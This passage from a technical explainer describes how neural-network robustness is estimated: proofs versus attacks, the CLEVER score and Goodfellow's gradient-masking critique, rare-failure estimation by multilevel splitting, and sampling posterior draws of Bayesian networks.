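The theorem's construction uses some weights in two places, as a convolutional layer does when it applies the same filter across an image. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard when every connection has its own independently varying weight, as in the fully connected networks used in most of the Bayesian experiments above.

The theorem also concerns whether every weight setting in a box is safe, not the posterior probability of the safe settings. Probabilistic robustness could be 0.999 even if some setting in the box fails, and decision robustness could hold as well. The result applies to the safety check inside the method of Wicker and colleagues, at least for networks with shared weights, but it doesn't classify the computational complexity of either Bayesian robustness property. It also doesn't rule out interval or linear bounds,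 which stay fast and valid because they can leave some safe boxes unproved.

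## What it takes to estimate local robustness

When a verifier runs out of time, it returns neither a proof nor a counterexample. People then estimate robustness by attacking the network, sampling its gradients or testing random perturbations. All three usually take less computation than a proof, but they support different conclusions.

| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A proof succeeds at distance ε | The robustness radius is at least ε |
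| An attack succeeds with a change of length r | The robustness radius is at most r |
| An attack fails at distance ε | Nothing certain about the radius |
| The largest sampled gradient norm is G | The local Lipschitz constant is at least G |
| No failures in n random perturbations | The failure probability is probably below about 3/n |

Proofs give a lower bound on the robustness radius, and attacks give an upper bound. For the network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1 at (1, 1), interval arithmetic proves robustness at any ℓ∞ distance below 0.25. An attack that lowers both coordinates by 0.6 changes the decision, so the radius lies between 0.25 and 0.6, and its exact value is 0.5. A weaker attack that needed a change of 0.9 would give a correct but looser upper bound, and treating that bound as the radius would overstate the network's robustness.

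Sampled gradients are harder to interpret. Dividing the score by the true local Lipschitz constant gives a guaranteed radius. A sample can miss the steepest point, so it may underestimate the constant but never overestimate it. The quotient may then be larger than the guaranteed radius, and possibly larger than the true radius too, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true radius.

The estimate can still be accurate. In the same network, the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the relevant norm for ℓ∞ perturbations, is 2 everywhere within distance 1 of (1, 1). A single sampled gradient therefore gives an estimate of 1/2 = 0.5, which is the exact radius and twice the radius proved using intervals. But the sample alone doesn't show that the estimate is exact.

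### The CLEVER score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed this idea into a score that they named CLEVER. Let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class j, and let L be the largest gradient norm of g within a distance R of the input x₀. The decision can't change to class j within

min(g(x₀)/L, R).

The smallest of these values over all other classes is a lower bound on the robustness radius. The formula caps the bound at R because L might be larger outside the ball, according to the documentation of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library that includes CLEVER.

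The formula is a valid guarantee if L is exact, but CLEVER only estimates L. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the 500 maxima and uses the fitted limit as its estimate of L. The estimate can therefore be larger than any gradient norm in the sample.

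The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. As the number of independent draws grows, their rescaled maximum can approach only three families of distributions, and the reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper limit. This result doesn't strictly apply to a ReLU network, whose gradient takes only finitely many values, although there may be so many values that this hardly matters. Weng and colleagues found that a statistical test rarely rejected the reverse Weibull fit. However, a good fit to the sampled maxima can't rule out a steep region that no sample reached.

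They compared the scores with the distances at which a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner succeeded. The table shows average ℓ2 distances when the attacker aims for a particular wrong class. The runner-up is the wrong class with the highest predicted probability.

| Network | Target class | Successful attack | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Random | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Random | 0.595 | 0.466 |
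| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| Convolutional with capped ReLUs, MNIST | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |

In the last two rows, the average score is higher than the average distance of a successful attack, so many of the individual scores can't be lower bounds. These errors can be detected only when an attack succeeds at a distance smaller than the score. For Inception-v3, the score was too high for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, though Weng and colleagues say the excess was fairly small. For the other two ImageNet networks, it was too high for at most 4% of images.

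CLEVER also takes a lot of computation for a sampling method. It needs 512,000 gradients for each target class, so covering all 999 wrong classes for one ImageNet image would take about 511 million. A typical training run of 90 epochs on 1.2 million images computes about 108 million. Weng and colleagues tested three target classes per ImageNet image.

### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Goodfellow's counterexample masks the gradients of an ordinary, vulnerable network by placing a rounding function in front of it:

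h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

With c = 255, this rounds each pixel to the next of 255 steps, which hardly changes an image or the network's vulnerability. But h is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score, R.

A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so one could reply that CLEVER was never meant for it. Goodfellow answers this by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. A one-dimensional classifier shows the effect:

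f(x) = 1 − 200·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 200·ReLU(x − 0.51).

A classifier's score could be 1 up to x = 0.5, then fall linearly to −1 at x = 0.51. The robustness radius at x = 0 would be 0.505, where the score crosses zero. If we sample points uniformly between −1 and 1, each has a 0.5% chance of landing on the ramp, so 100 samples all miss it about 61% of the time. Every sampled gradient is then zero and the estimated radius is 1, nearly twice the true radius. CLEVER's 512,000 samples would almost certainly find this ramp, but they would have a 99.7% chance of missing one a million times narrower.

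Numerical rounding can have the same effect by accident, as it did in Walter and colleagues' scaled ResNets. Goodfellow points out that CLEVER doesn't indicate when this happens, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied later the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They apply the rounding function h when computing the network's output but treat it as the identity when computing gradients, which is reasonable because h(x) ≈ x. They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 ImageNet images, either reducing each colour channel to 3 bits or compressing the images as JPEGs. The transformations no longer inflated the score. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with reduced colours and 0.115 with compression.

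They concluded that this removes Goodfellow's concern when the evaluator has full access to the network. The correction does work for a known rounding step, but Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work once the user knows what is hiding the gradients and can correct for it. His objection about silent failures still stands, because the evaluator has to identify the cause first. Even with the correction, CLEVER gives an estimate rather than a bound.

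The July 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues still presents CLEVER as a way to estimate local Lipschitz constants. The local bounds that Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2025 serve a similar purpose but hold for every point in the ball, so they are preferable when the network is small enough for them to be computed.

### Testing the attack as well as the network

Because gradient masking also defeats PGD, evaluators often run AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. If they suspect masking, they also design an attack for the particular network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes designing these attacks as time-consuming, with no obvious procedure. It proposes measuring the degree of masking, so that evaluators could detect it without building a new attack each time.

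Feng and colleagues showed with their corrected evaluations that Bayesian neural networks need such adapted attacks too. Arce and colleagues cite two further papers from 2025 with successful attacks on Bayesian models, and note that an attacker can target the whole predictive distribution rather than just the predicted class.

Some failed attacks are easy to detect. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image a single class, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy at this distance is at most 10%. An attack that leaves the measured accuracy at 40% is therefore failing. An attack that passes this check may still be weak at smaller distances.

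### Worst-case changes and random changes

Local robustness concerns the worst permitted change. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead measures robustness by the probability that a randomly chosen perturbation changes the decision. This probability depends on the chosen distribution over inputs, such as the uniform distribution on a ball.

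In high dimensions, a classifier can withstand most random perturbations that are much larger than the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. For example, a linear classifier with 784 inputs, a weight vector of length 1 and a score of 1 has an ℓ2 robustness radius of 1. A random perturbation moves the input mostly parallel to the decision boundary, and its component perpendicular to the boundary is typically only about 1/√784 = 1/28 of its length.

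| Length of perturbation | Is the network robust at this distance? | Probability that a random direction changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0 |
| 1.01 | No | less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ |
| 5 | No | about 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | No | about 0.25% |

Testing three million random perturbations of length 5 would probably reveal no failures, even though an attacker can cause one with a perturbation of length 1.

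Webb and colleagues defend the failure probability for cases where perturbations occur by chance and some risk is acceptable. Their example is a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly make some mistakes, so it is more useful to know how common counterexamples are than to know that one exists. They accept that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more when there is a capable attacker.

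### The cost of finding no failures

Suppose random perturbations fail with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, we need

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2,995,700.

About three million tests without a failure are therefore enough. If one test fails, the same conclusion requires about 4.7 million tests in total. Lowering the limit to one in a billion raises the number of failure-free tests needed to about three billion.

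The computation time depends on the network. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to draw five million samples from a DenseNet with two million parameters, so three million samples would take about 36 minutes. Repeating this for 10,000 test images would take 250 days on the same hardware. The results would apply only to the chosen distribution of perturbations and would not establish anything certain about the robustness radius.

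### Estimating rare failures

If failures are very rare, plain sampling spends nearly all its time on inputs far from the decision boundary. Webb and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. Let s be the highest wrong score minus the score of the original class, so a failure is an input with s ≥ 0. The method works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs from the chosen distribution and compute s for each.
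2. Keep the tenth of them with the highest s, and use the lowest value among these as the new threshold.
3. Copy the remaining inputs until there are as many as before.
4. Move each copy by a sequence of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
5. Repeat from the second step until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares of inputs that passed each threshold.

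If one in ten inputs passes the threshold at each of eight stages, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 random steps per input at each stage, this takes about 80 million evaluations of the network. In the ideal case, the standard error is about 8.5% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 14 billion evaluations for the same relative accuracy. For common failures, however, plain sampling needs fewer evaluations than splitting, because each stage of splitting takes ten million at these settings.

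Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had already proved or disproved 500 properties of this network, finding counterexamples to 172. Splitting found counterexamples to the same 172 and to no others. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the rarest. A typical run took three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling. On the DenseNet, the two methods agreed where failures were common enough to compare them, and splitting took 5 to 15 minutes while plain sampling took an hour.

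The method is unbiased if the inputs at each stage are perfect random samples from the region above the threshold and s has a continuous distribution. In practice, the random steps may not spread the copies over the whole region. If failures lie in two separate areas and the early stages keep only inputs leading to one of them, the estimate leaves out the other. Webb and colleagues needed more random steps on CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input dimensions as MNIST, to reach an accuracy similar to that on MNIST.

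The method doesn't use gradients, so it can still work with Goodfellow's rounding function, because the scores change when an input moves past several rounding steps. But it works only if s rises on the way to a failure. The one-dimensional classifier above has a constant score until a ramp just before its boundary, so all the inputs before the ramp tie and no threshold separates the promising ones from the rest.

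Splitting also needs a stopping rule, or it would run forever on a network with no failures. Webb and colleagues report a probability of zero once the estimate falls below a chosen limit, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. In the linear example, perturbations of length 1.01 fail with a probability far below this limit, so the method would return zero even though the network is not robust at that distance. The share of inputs with a reported probability of zero is therefore an upper estimate of the share that is locally robust, while the share with a certificate is a lower bound.

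### Two levels of testing in Bayesian networks

Estimating the probabilistic robustness of a Bayesian neural network requires drawing networks from the posterior and testing each one.

In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) calculate how many draws this takes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of robust draws is within θ of the true probability, with a chance of error of at most γ, if the number of independent draws is at least

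n = ln(2/γ)/(2θ²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence, both θ and γ are 0.01, and

n = ln(200)/0.0002 ≈ 26,492.

If each draw needs a proof that takes up to five minutes, the calculation can take 92 days for one input at one distance. The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the network, but the time per proof usually does.

Cardelli and colleagues accept a larger error to make the method practical. They set θ and γ to 0.075, which requires at most 292 draws, or about a day at five minutes each. They also recalculate the required number of draws after each one, using a bound that is tighter when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Once they are confident enough that the probability is above 0.9, 181 draws suffice.

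The saving is larger at high precision. With θ = γ = 0.01 and half of the permitted error reserved for the confidence interval that the bound relies on, their formula requires about 2,750 draws if probabilistic robustness is known to be above 0.98. This reduces the time from 92 days to about nine and a half.

The guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of draws, not any error in the approximate posterior. It also requires independent draws, but successive samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) are usually correlated, so 26,492 of them may be only as informative as a much smaller number of independent draws.

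The estimate depends just as much on how each drawn network is tested. Cardelli and colleagues verified networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, but because of the verifier's limits they allowed changes only in a small part of each image. For the full MNIST dataset and the traffic-sign networks, they used gradient-based attacks instead of proofs. When an attack fails, the network counts as robust, even if a better attack would have succeeded. This error can only make the estimated share of robust networks too high, and drawing more networks doesn't correct it.

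Counting only proved draws as robust underestimates the robust share, because a verifier may run out of time on a robust network. Using both a verifier and an attack shows how much the undecided draws could change the estimate. Suppose that out of 1,000 draws, a verifier proves 600 robust and an attack succeeds on 250. The other 150 are undecided, so the share of robust draws is between 0.60 and 0.75. By Hoeffding's inequality, sampling error adds about 0.05 on each side at 99% confidence.

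Decision robustness is easier to check at a single altered input. Estimating a class's average probability there to within 0.01 at 99% confidence also takes 26,492 draws, but each draw requires only one pass through a network instead of a proof. Confirming that a proposed adversarial input changes the averaged decision therefore takes little computation, though it requires fresh draws rather than those used to find the input. Showing that no such input exists still requires examining the whole region.

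### What a reliable weight-space measure would save

A weight norm takes a fraction of a second to compute for most networks in these experiments. If it reliably indicated robustness, it could replace many of the calculations above.

A developer with 1,000 candidate networks could screen them by ranking them on the measure and running strong attacks on only the best ten. But in Kim and colleagues' comparison, choosing the ten networks with the best path norms would have been little better than choosing ten at random.

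Another use would be to sort posterior draws before verifying them. Suppose half of all draws are robust, and a measure splits them into two equal groups, one with 95% robust draws and the other with 5%. One can then verify a random sample from each group and average the two results. The variance within each group is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, compared with 0.25 across all draws, so the same precision takes about a fifth as many proofs. The estimate remains unbiased even if the measure is wrong about many draws, because verification still determines which sampled draws are robust. But a weak measure that splits the draws into groups with 55% and 45% robust would reduce the number of proofs by only 1%.

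A reliable measure could also help extend a verification result to a retrained model. If a verifier has shown that a two-class network's score stays above 0.4 throughout a region, the decision there also holds for any new network whose score differs by less than 0.4 at every input in the region. We can't determine whether the scores are that close from the distance between the two sets of weights, as the example of reordered hidden units showed. After a small update, one could bound the score difference by propagating a box of weights that contains both networks, but after training from a new random seed the box would usually be far too large to give a useful bound.

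Without a weight-space measure that predicts local robustness, each new network needs its own tests. Checking one distance for Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks and 100 images could take up to 83 hours, and the networks' robustness on any other image would still be uncertain.
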